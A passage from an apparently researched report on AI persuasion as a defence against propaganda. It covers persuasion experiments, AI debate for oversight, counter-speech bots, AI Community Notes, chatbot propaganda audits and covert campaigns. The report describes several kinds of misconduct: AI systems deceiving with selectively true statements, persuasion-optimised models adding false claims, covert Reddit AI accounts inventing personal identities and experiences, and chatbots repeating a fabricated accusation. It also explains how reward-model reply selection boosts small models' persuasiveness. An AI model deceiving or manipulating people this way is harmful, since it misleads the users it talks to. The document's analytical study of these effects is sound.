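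The paper's chemtrail theory shows how this could work. Suppose that an AI makes only these three claims (the wording is invented):

- the trails behind aircraft can stay in the sky for hours;
- scientists have proposed spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet;
- tests of outdoor air can find aluminium.

All three statements are true, and together they suggest a secret spraying programme, but they don't help prove that one exists. The AI has left out that the trails are ice crystals and last longer in cold, humid air, that a proposal doesn't show a programme exists, and that ordinary dust contains aluminium. A fact-checker who judged each sentence separately would find nothing wrong.

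A defender can also mislead people with true statements. After a shooting, an official chatbot could list everything investigators have confirmed but leave out that nobody knows the motive. Readers would think the case was closed. A defender who wants to be honest therefore needs a stricter rule than "say only true things". For example, the rule could require the system to give the best evidence against its conclusion and say what remains unknown.

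Checking for manipulative language cannot replace such a rule. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured belief change in conversations between 1,035 people and an AI that often had a hidden aim. The manipulative tactics that automated detectors found did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed, which is also a reason for auditors of defensive systems not to rely on such detectors alone.

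### What makes an AI persuasive

Facts, or statements that look like facts, seem to account for most of AI's persuasive effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. The study covered 707 issues and compared different models, instructions and kinds of training.

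When the researchers told the models to concentrate on facts and evidence, opinions moved by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when they told the models only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than this plain instruction, and so did deep canvassing, a technique that draws out people's own experiences. On average, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Personalising the arguments added only 0.4 points.

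Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But the later training that shapes how a model responds could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

The researchers also trained a reward model, a second AI that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as that of the earlier GPT-4o. An influence campaign would therefore not need the best models or their developers' permission.

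A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, but in *Just the Facts*, a single tailored message corrected conspiracy beliefs about as well as a dialogue. The amount of relevant evidence could explain both results, since a 200-word message holds far fewer claims than a nine-minute conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study with human opponents, supports this explanation. It matched AI systems against people who included world champion debaters. The AI moved opinions by about 14 points and the debaters by about 8. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did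 no better than debaters who had practised against it.

### More persuasion, less accuracy

The methods that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but the share varied with how the researchers had set up the persuading AI.

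| Change to the AI | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Told to concentrate on facts and evidence | +2.3 on average | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
| Trained to imitate persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3* | +4.9 |
| Told to invent information (one Llama model) | −0.7* | −2.5 |

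The third row is the most surprising, because instructing a model to use more facts increased the share of its claims that were false. A plausible reason is that a model asked for more and more evidence runs out of well-supported claims and adds weaker ones.

The last row suggests that false claims are a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. A model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, false claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

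An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) found that an AI using personalised arguments and invented statistics changed people's positions in 51 per cent of debates, compared with 32 per cent for texts written by humans. But the experiment had only 33 participants, and the AI was also personalised and interactive, unlike the texts, so the invented statistics may have made no difference.

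If false claims are only a by-product, a defender can in principle avoid them without becoming less persuasive. The fourth row of the table and the truth constraint both support this. The danger comes from rewarding the system only for changing minds.

### Training a defender to win arguments

Suppose a government agency trains its debunking chatbot by rewarding the replies that most reduce belief in a rumour. Replies that make more claims will tend to score higher, and a false claim will lower a reply's score only if the people in the conversations notice it and resist.

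People mostly do not notice when a persuader makes false claims. In the study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and just as closely with people's sense of having learned a lot.

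In the most persuasive set-ups that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues identified, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The average set-up made 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent, or about one, were inaccurate. A chatbot trained like the most persuasive ones could reduce belief in one rumour while spreading several new errors that its operator would not see.

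Competition for an audience can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small language models learned from simulated voters, customers and social media users which messages won. Although the models were instructed to stay truthful, the share of campaign messages containing disinformation rose from 5.7 to about 7 per cent in one and from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent in the other.

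These increases are modest. On social media, disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts in one model but fell in the other. The voters were AI simulations, so the experiment shows a risk in the training method rather than what would happen in a real campaign.

A defender could avoid much of the problem by fact-checking every reply and rejecting those that fail before considering how persuasive the rest are. Limiting the number of claims would also help, because people can check three claims but not thirty. This would probably make each conversation less persuasive, but a defender who wants people to be able to judge for themselves should accept that.

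### When people can check the answer

The truthful side has a clearer advantage when people already know something about the subject and have a reason to get it right. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. For each question, a human or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards the right answer or the wrong one.

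People chose the answer Claude argued for in 88.6 per cent of cases when that answer was right and 45.7 per cent when it was wrong. Some would have chosen the right answer anyway, so these figures overstate the effect of honest persuasion. Claude also persuaded better than paid humans did, by about 10 percentage points when the persuasion was deceptive and 3.5 when it was honest.

Claude's influence declined as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues link the decline to people discovering that Claude was unreliable, since it gave everyone a mix of good and bad advice. A consistently honest defender might keep its influence longer than a liar, although the experiment did not test this. This advantage would depend on people finding out who had been right, which is easier in a quiz than in politics.

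### When both sides reach the same person

Most of the experiments so far have given each person one persuader at a time. Researchers have also tested having two AIs argue in front of the same person, mainly because they hope such debates could help humans supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In half of the sessions, two AIs argued opposite sides, with sources, and in the other half, a single AI argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Participants could question the AIs.

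The debates raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. With the single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The debates helped COVID-19 sceptics about as much as people with mainstream views.

The single-adviser sessions also show that an adviser with no opponent persuades better when it is right. About 75 per cent of people who were wrong changed to the correct answer when the adviser was right, but about half of those who were right still gave up their answer when the adviser was wrong.

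Debate can also help on subjects that people know little about. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Debates raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 per cent. A single adviser made no significant difference. More than four in ten people still chose the wrong answer after hearing both sides, and accuracy did not improve significantly on a related question that the debate had not covered.

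The debaters have to be good enough to expose each other's mistakes. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges reached 84 per cent accuracy after debates between humans, compared with 74 per cent after hearing one human. With the AI systems of the time, debate (78 per cent) did no better than hearing one AI (80 per cent), partly because the AI debaters quoted much less useful evidence than the humans did.

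It is less clear whether a defender should speak first or last. *First Impressions* (2026) found that an AI summary of a product influenced people more when they saw it before customer reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence in either position. *When Order Matters* (2026) similarly found that in debates among AI agents, a strong model had more influence on the group's answer if it spoke first.

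Earlier research had found that judges can favour the second speaker, so Carro and colleagues had their debaters write at the same time. The corrections tested by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came second and more than undid the first message. The study did not test the reverse order, in which someone hears the truth first and then meets a skilled promoter of the falsehood. Prebunking is meant to prepare people for that situation.

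These experiments are also fairer than most real contests. Both AIs had the same number of turns, and the participants' task was to find the right answer. During an influence campaign, one person may see twenty false posts and no correction, while another may see only the correction and first hear of the rumour from it. Even if two sides are equally persuasive, their effects do not cancel out when they reach different people or one side speaks far more often.

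If both sides can use the best models, some of the power passes to the companies that make them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that a developer could tilt a contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Something like this already happened when GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote conspiracy theories. Few people would object to that, but the same control would let a company stop its models from arguing for one side of an election.

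## Do the effects hold outside experiments?

Field tests suggest that defensive persuasion can do some good outside experiments, but the effects there are smaller or harder to measure. Most of these tests record what people click, post or like rather than what they believe. Debunking dialogues produced the largest effects on belief, but in people recruited for a study.

### From a trial to a campaign

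Unlike a trial, a campaign has to find the people who hold a belief among everyone else and get their attention.

Van der Linden and colleagues tested a 19-second prebunking video as an Instagram ad. It appeared on screen about 889,000 times and reached 375,597 people, but only 12 per cent of them watched at least half of it. Presentation made a large difference in pilot tests of three versions, where the share of plays that reached the halfway point ranged from 5 to 14 per cent.

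A dialogue requires much more attention than a video. The debunking dialogues of 2024 averaged over eight minutes. In the prebunking trial by Linegar and colleagues, many people barely used their chatbot, even though they had agreed to take part in a survey. Nobody has shown how many people who believe a rumour would start such a conversation unprompted.

People who choose to talk to an official chatbot might not be typical. The 2024 dialogues worked better on people who trusted AI and institutions, and such people are probably also more willing to use an official chatbot. A campaign could then report a large average effect among its users while reaching few of the people it was built for.

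### Three results on one scale

The main results look easy to rank once they are on the same scale from 0 to 100.

| Defence | Who took part | Compared with | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written warning about election rumours | Registered voters, whatever they believed | Placebo material | about 3 points |
| Debunking dialogue days after a shooting | People with conspiratorial views about it | Unrelated chat | about 7 points |
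| Debunking dialogue about a theory of the person's choice | People who were undecided about it | Their own earlier rating | about 12 points |

The ranking is misleading because the samples differ. Many of the registered voters hardly believed the rumours, and someone who starts at 10 can fall by at most 10 points. This is only part of the explanation, since the warning worked about as well on Republicans, who started at around 70. Participants in the third trial could move in either direction and had no settled view. That trial also lacked a neutral control group.

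Across a whole population, the warning could even reduce belief more than the dialogue. Suppose one in four adults believes a theory, and a dialogue lowers belief by 7 points among believers and has no effect on anyone else. If every adult had the conversation, average belief would fall by 7 ÷ 4, or 1.75 points. That is less than the 3 points for the warning, which also takes less time.

A defender should therefore use a short warning for a broad public that has not yet made up its mind, and a dialogue for believers who are willing to talk. Neither result shows how well a defence would work on believers who are unwilling to talk.

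### What a warning costs

Van der Linden and colleagues paid $8.25 for every thousand times their video appeared, so a million appearances would cost $8,250. A hopeful estimate of what this buys needs three assumptions:

- each appearance reaches a different person;
- 20 per cent of these people watch half the video, the top of the range the team had expected;
- all of them gain the 21.4 percentage points measured in the trial.

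An additional 1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.214 = 42,800 people would then recognise the technique, at a cost of 19 cents each. But the trial's design has weaknesses, so the true gain could be much smaller. If it were a quarter as large, 10,700 more people would recognise the technique, at 77 cents each.

The first two assumptions are also too generous. In the actual campaign, each person saw the ad more than twice on average, and 12 per cent watched half of it. At those rates, a million appearances produce about 50,900 viewers instead of 200,000.

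| Reach and attention | Gain per viewer | More people recognise the technique | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: one person per appearance, 20% watch half | 21.4 points | 42,800 | $0.19 |
| Assumed, as above | A quarter of that | 10,700 | $0.77 |
| As in the actual campaign | 21.4 points | about 10,900 | $0.76 |
| As in the actual campaign | A quarter of that | about 2,700 | about $3 |

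Even the last figure is low for political advertising, but it is the cost of getting one more person to recognise a technique in a quiz, not to resist it. If one in ten of those people went on to reject a misleading post they would otherwise have believed, the cost would be about $30 for each person who did so. The trial did not measure resistance, so the one-in-ten rate is only an illustration. The cost also excludes making and testing the video and paying staff.

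AI can make the video or text cheaper to produce, but it does not lower the price of ad space in people's feeds, so better arguments save little money for a defender who has to buy an audience.

### Replying to hateful posts

A defender can reply directly to harmful posts instead of buying ads. Researchers have tested this mostly on hate speech, using public replies that encourage the author or other readers to reconsider (called counter-speech). Unlike most studies of persuasion, these trials measure what people do on a real platform. But a hateful post need not contain a false claim, so the results apply only partly to propaganda.

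Early results with messages written by people were encouraging. In 2021, Hangartner and colleagues reported an experiment with 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. Users who received a reply appealing to empathy then posted about a third fewer such comments than the control group, according to the Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*. Replies that used humour or warned of consequences had no consistent effect.

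A later experiment, *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025), confirmed part of this. It studied the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets. Of those who received a reply asking them to see things from a minority's point of view, 8.7 per cent deleted their tweet, compared with 5.1 per cent of the control group. Tweets that received these replies also got fewer likes. However, their senders did not post significantly less xenophobic material over the next four weeks. Of the 418 answers to the replies, 13 were apologetic and 180 repeated the hostility or attacked the account that had replied.

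The clearest test of openly AI-written replies took place in Poland in August and September 2023. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, ran an account on X that identified itself as a bot. It looked for posts that dehumanised Ukrainian refugees and answered them in four steps:

1. Software searched for new posts four times a day and flagged those likely to be hateful.
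2. It picked the three most relevant texts from a collection of 23 checked articles.
3. GPT-4 wrote a reply of up to 200 characters, often with a link to one of the articles.
4. A person approved or rejected the reply within 45 minutes.

The researchers posted 753 replies and left 729 similar posts unanswered for comparison. Among original posts that gained at least 10 views afterwards, those with a reply received 23 per cent fewer likes per view. Among posts that gained at least 100 views, the difference was 8 per cent and not statistically significant. Replies deeper in a thread made no significant difference either. The bot therefore had its clearest effect on posts that few people saw, but influence campaigns do most of their harm through widely seen posts.

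The treated and control groups may also have differed slightly, because reviewers discarded some treated posts to which GPT-4 had written a poor answer. Control posts received no answers, so none could be discarded for this reason. The bot also drew other users into the thread. Among original posts with at least 10 new views, those the bot answered received about two and a half times as many further replies per view as those it did not, excluding the bot's own. On a platform that promotes active threads, this could spread the hateful post further, although Podolak and colleagues did not find that views rose.

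GPT-4 cost under five cents per reply in 2023, and human checking was the larger burden. Reviewers rejected 406 of 1,282 drafts, 238 of them because the original post was not hateful. Without this review, the bot would have publicly rebuked hundreds of people for hate speech they had not posted.

A larger experiment gives less reason for optimism. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, replied to hateful posts on X and followed 2,664 users for two weeks. Some users received a standard message, and others received one that an AI had tailored to their post. Each message, standard or tailored, either appealed to empathy or warned that such posts could damage the user's reputation.

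The standard warning did best. Its recipients posted about one fewer hateful message than the control group, which averaged nine. The tailored AI warnings had no such effect. Of the users who received a tailored appeal to empathy, 3.7 per cent deleted their post, compared with 7.1 per cent of those who received no reply.

These results are weaker than the paper's title suggests. Bär and colleagues compared four kinds of message with the control group on three outcomes, and two of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in every 20 comparisons, so neither the benefit of the standard warning nor the harm of the AI's empathetic messages is well established. The replies came from accounts made to look like ordinary people, whose owners revealed the experiment only afterwards. Bär and colleagues suspect that some users recognised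 the AI's style and felt deceived. If so, an account labelled as a bot might have done better, or people might have ignored it.

The trials had conflicting results on what to write. Hangartner and colleagues found that empathy worked and warnings did not, while Bär and colleagues found the reverse. An observational study of more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions, *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, found that the least hate followed simple statements of opinion without insults. None of these findings supports the idea that AI's ability to tailor a reply gives it an advantage here.

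### AI-written notes under misleading posts

People may question a defender's right to respond if it acts on its own authority. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, addresses this by letting users decide which notes appear. Contributors write short notes with sources about misleading posts, and other contributors rate them. A note appears under the post only if contributors who usually disagree in their ratings find it helpful. X now also accepts notes from AI systems, labels them and puts them through the same ratings.

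Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built such a system and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched the web and X for evidence. A second model wrote a note unless it classified the post as not needing one, which happened in about a third of cases. Each note then had to pass automatic checks of its links, length and tone.

Li and Bakker compared the system's 1,614 published notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts, using ratings from 42,521 contributors. Politically neutral and left-leaning contributors rated the AI's notes about 10 points higher on a 0–100 helpfulness scale, but right-leaning contributors rated them only about 1 point higher. Raters were more likely to say the AI's notes had good sources and less likely to call them argumentative.

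Although the AI's notes received better ratings, about 13 per cent of them appeared publicly, compared with 18 per cent of those written by people. One likely reason is that the AI's notes came later. X let AI systems work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, so when a post received both kinds of note, the human one usually came first. The AI's notes then collected fewer ratings, and X's formula holds back notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from contributors who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher but were not significantly more likely to qualify for display.

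The AI was most successful on health claims and conspiracy theories, for which good sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Its typical mistake was to correct jokes, satire and opinions, and raters marked its notes as unnecessary more often than human ones (37 per cent against 26). Like the Polish bot, which also raised false alarms, it was better at finding counter-evidence than at judging whether a post needed it.

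Eight AI bots write half of all notes on X, according to a May 2026 report by Alexios Mantzarlis that Li and Bakker cite. Users can still block any note through their ratings, but a few operators now influence which posts get notes.

Readers also see notes that correct false posts, but none that support true posts others have wrongly doubted. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that contributors sometimes write notes confirming that a post is true, but a rule of the system keeps these notes from appearing under it. Whether seeing only corrections makes readers more sceptical in general is unknown and cannot be determined from helpfulness ratings.

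### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Anyone on X can also tag Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. Unlike a note, the answer comes within seconds and needs nobody's approval. Renault and colleagues, cited in *Fact-check?*, counted about 1.56 million such requests in English to Grok and a similar assistant, Perplexity, over eight months of 2025.

People who ask Grok to check a claim are willing to hear the answer, but this kind of fact-checking has limited reach. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, analysed 169,137 requests from Grok's first three months on the platform. Only 18 per cent of the requests asked it to verify something, and more than three-quarters of users tagged it just once. The answers rarely reached anyone except the person who had asked. Grok usually answered before a Community Note appeared, but the two systems mostly dealt with different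 posts.

Renault and colleagues also asked professional fact-checkers to judge 188 posts. Grok-3, then the current model, agreed with a fact-checker in 57.9 per cent of cases, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other in 59.3 per cent. By this measure, Grok was almost as good as a second fact-checker. However, the low agreement between fact-checkers means that many of the posts had no obvious verdict, so the test cannot show how often Grok was wrong about a clear falsehood.

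The assistants also drew different audiences. People who turned to Grok were more often Republican, and those who turned to Perplexity were more often Democratic. A chatbot persuades less when people think it is biased against them, so several assistants with different reputations may reach more of the public than one official service. But this partisan split would become a weakness if the assistants began to give each side the answers it wanted.

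### How chatbots answer questions about propaganda

Far more people use chatbots privately than tag one on X, and a private chat already works as a defence whenever someone asks about a false story. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) measured how well this defence works. NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July they put all 30 questions to the six chatbots most used in the United States.

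The chatbots rejected the false story about three-quarters of the time. To count as a rejection, an answer had to contradict the story at the start, assess it accurately and reach the right conclusion. In June, for example, Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot pointed out that the premise was false.

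NPR counted partial corrections as failures. In one case, Meta AI attributed an invented report about Ukrainian soldiers in France to a real magazine, and said only in the sixth paragraph, which many readers would not have reached, that it could find no official confirmation.

Chatbots should be compared with what people would otherwise use. They left a false story completely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above those results did worse than both. Google's summaries rejected most of the false stories, while Microsoft Bing's usually failed to. The accuracy of these summaries matters because people see them without choosing to consult an AI, and Google's users cannot turn them off.

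Google objected that such questions are rare and unlike normal use. That is a fair point about how often people meet these errors, but it is less fair as a point about a defence against propaganda, which is needed for these very questions. The test also covered only 15 stories, all in English. NPR cites a study in *Nature* that found that models describe China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese, probably because state media dominate the Chinese text available to them.

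The choice of chatbot matters too. Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) reports another NewsGuard audit, in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to reject false pro-China claims 53 per cent of the time.

An answer that rejects the main falsehood can still contain other errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI, which asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. NPR judged only the central claims, so the two results are compatible.

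### The fake video of James Talarico

The NPR test used stories that fact-checkers had already examined, but a false story can reach many people before then. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated, and independent researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

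Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked several AI tools about the accusation. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated it. The AI Overview summary above Google's search results also repeated it, citing pages that did not mention the matter. Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the election the month before.

In an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the former intelligence official Jessica Brandt attributes the failure to a data void, a subject on which reliable information does not yet exist. A chatbot with web search depends on what others have published, which in the first hours of a rumour may be little more than the rumour itself. The chatbot then presents the rumour as an authoritative answer. The attackers may not have been targeting chatbots.

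Other evidence fits this explanation. In a working paper that NPR cites, Morgan Wack found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. In NPR's own test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers Anthropic's Claude got wrong than in those it got right.

An attacker can also fill a void on purpose. In a NewsGuard test, Copilot cited an article from AmigoNews.net to support a false claim about a petition against Taiwan's president. The site belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. ChatGPT handled the same subject better in the NPR test, noting that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data.

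The three-quarters success rate therefore applies to chatbots once a story has been checked, and is weak evidence of how they perform on the first day. During that day a chatbot should say that it has found only thin or unreliable sources, which it can do without knowing the truth. A defender can also shorten this period by publishing a dated, sourced rebuttal that chatbots can find. The danger that a rebuttal will spread an obscure rumour, as in the Bondi Junction case, no longer applies after 850,000 views in a day. A rebuttal on an official website may do more good than a new chatbot, because it improves the answers of the chatbots people already use.

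## What has covert counter-persuasion achieved and cost?

The American and British governments have hidden their part in campaigns against hostile propaganda. The best-known campaigns either drew little attention or had unknown effects, and their exposure led to official reviews and public anger. Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit seemed to persuade people much better, but they were answering users who had asked for counter-arguments.

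### Fake accounts in Central Asia and the Middle East

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts that promoted the interests of the United States and its allies. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022) found a series of covert campaigns in the data, spanning almost five years. Twitter gave the United States and Britain as the presumed countries of origin, and Meta gave the United States. Neither company named an organisation, but Reuters later linked some of the accounts to the US military.

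The accounts criticised Russia, China and Iran, often for real abuses such as the killing of civilians in Ukraine. Their operators posed as Iraqi activists and Iranian women, gave some of these characters AI-generated faces, and set up sham news outlets. One outlet, Vostochnaya Pravda, claimed to debunk myths and share "absolute facts" about Central Asia. Another account had previously identified itself as a US Central Command account based in Florida, but by 2022 it had a fake face and posed as an individual in Iraq.

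Few people responded to the campaign. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19 per cent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers, and the Central Asian Facebook pages had probably bought some of their followers. Two of the campaign's videos drew hundreds of thousands of views, but one of them showed an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared their connection to the US military.

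The campaigns are unlikely to have changed many minds, because posts that hardly anyone likes or shares seldom reach many people. However, likes do not measure belief, and some people may have read the posts without reacting.

Some of the content was also unreliable. One tweet repeated an unverified claim that the bodies of Afghan refugees were coming back from Iran with organs missing. In *Pentagon PSYOP Scandal Demands an Urgent Debate on Propaganda Ethics* (2022), the political communication scholar Emma Briant calls this a blatant falsehood. The Pentagon began a broad review of its secret psychological operations soon after the accounts became public.

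### The Pentagon campaign against China's Covid vaccine

Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) exposed a more dangerous operation. From spring 2020 to mid-2021, the US military used fake accounts to spread distrust of Chinese medical aid, first in the Philippines and later in Central Asia and the Middle East.

The American campaign's motive was partly defensive. In March 2020 Chinese officials had suggested, without evidence, that an American service member might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and Chinese intelligence officers ran fake accounts that blamed a US Army laboratory. But a senior American officer also told Reuters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud." Commanders feared that China would gain influence in Southeast Asia by supplying masks and vaccines.

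Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the Philippine operation. One post called Chinese protective equipment, masks and vaccines fake. Accounts aimed at Muslims claimed China's vaccine contained pork gelatin, although its manufacturer, Sinovac, said it did not. Caution about an untested vaccine was reasonable in mid-2020, but the campaign continued into 2021, when Filipinos were already receiving the vaccine, which the World Health Organization also approved.

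The campaign's effect on health is unknown. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, against a government target of 70 million, and almost 24,000 had died of Covid-19. There were reasons for the low vaccination figure apart from the campaign. A dengue vaccine introduced in 2016 had already made many Filipinos wary of vaccination, many distrusted China, and Sinovac's vaccine had arrived only in March.

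Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. The fake accounts had a combined tens of thousands of followers in a country of more than 100 million people. The evidence does show that the military tried to discredit the main vaccine available to Filipinos during a deadly epidemic.

At least six senior State Department officials opposed the plan, but a secret 2019 order let commanders proceed without diplomats' approval. Facebook warned the Pentagon about the accounts in the summer of 2020. In spring 2021, the White House told the military to stop all anti-vaccine messages, though some posts continued through April.

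A Pentagon audit later found that military leaders had too little control over their contractors. It also criticised the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide where the accounts came from, a criticism of poor concealment rather than of the deception itself. Commanders must now work closely with US diplomats, and the rules restrict psychological operations aimed at whole populations.

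### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. The AI argued against whatever opinion a user had posted, so the experiment did not counter an influence campaign, but it offers rare evidence of how well hidden AI persuades people outside a laboratory.

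The researchers' anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. Software selected posts that could be answered without knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each to one of three kinds of AI reply. For each post, an AI wrote 16 drafts, another AI chose the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner for harmful content. The account typically waited about 15 minutes before posting the reply.

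| Author of the reply | What the AI was given | Replies that earned a delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | The post and a guess at the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% (13–25) |
| Generic AI | The post only | 17% (12–23) |
| AI in the forum's style | Training on replies that had earned deltas | 9% (5–14) |
| Human users | Not applicable | 3% (2–3) |

Profiling users made almost no difference. The gap between the first two rows is about one point, which is well within the margin of error. This fits the small effect of personalisation that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

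The comparison with humans is less certain. The AI accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the draft covers only 478 because the rest were later deleted. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI earned about 70 deltas. Even if it earned none on the deleted posts, its success rate would be about 7 per cent, still more than twice the human rate.

However, the researchers did not randomly assign posts to humans or AI, and the human average includes hurried replies, while each AI reply was the best of 16. The draft partly addresses this by comparing the AI with individual users. The personalised version did better than 98 per cent of the forum's most successful debaters. But users give up nothing by awarding a delta, and nobody checked whether they still held their new view a week later.

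Besides hiding that an AI was writing, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used an AI to classify 1,532 of the comments after moderators released them. About 43 per cent claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or a past trauma, and 65 per cent appealed to first-hand experience.

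An AI has no such experience, so these claims were invented. Readers may have changed their minds because of the invented experience rather than the argument, and neither analysis separates the two effects. The experiment therefore does not show that an honest AI account would have persuaded fewer people.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments, but said that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify it. In a reply quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the moderators did not accept "it has not been done before" as an excuse.

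404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* revealed another deception, in which the instructions for the AI that profiled users falsely stated that these users had given informed consent.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the study, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate. Reddit then banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and its chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university said its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. It promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish.

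### The British Home Office's hidden partners

In the British case, the government targeted its own citizens. The Research, Information and Communications Unit (RICU), part of the Home Office, produces messages against terrorism and extremism. In May 2016 the press revealed that RICU was trying to change the attitudes and behaviour of young British Muslims through community groups, often without disclosing its role. A Guardian article, reposted as Middle East Forum's *Revealed*, reports that the unit privately described its work as running at "industrial pace and scale". That describes how much the unit produced, not whether anyone turned away from extremism.

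Middle East Eye's *UK government 'running covert counter-extremism propaganda campaign'* describes two of the projects, both organised by a media company with close links to RICU. Fightback Starts Here looked like a campaign led by Muslims, and Help for Syria encouraged people to donate money instead of joining aid convoys. Some of the charities that fronted such campaigns did not know about the company's links to RICU, so the secrecy deceived them as well as the audience.

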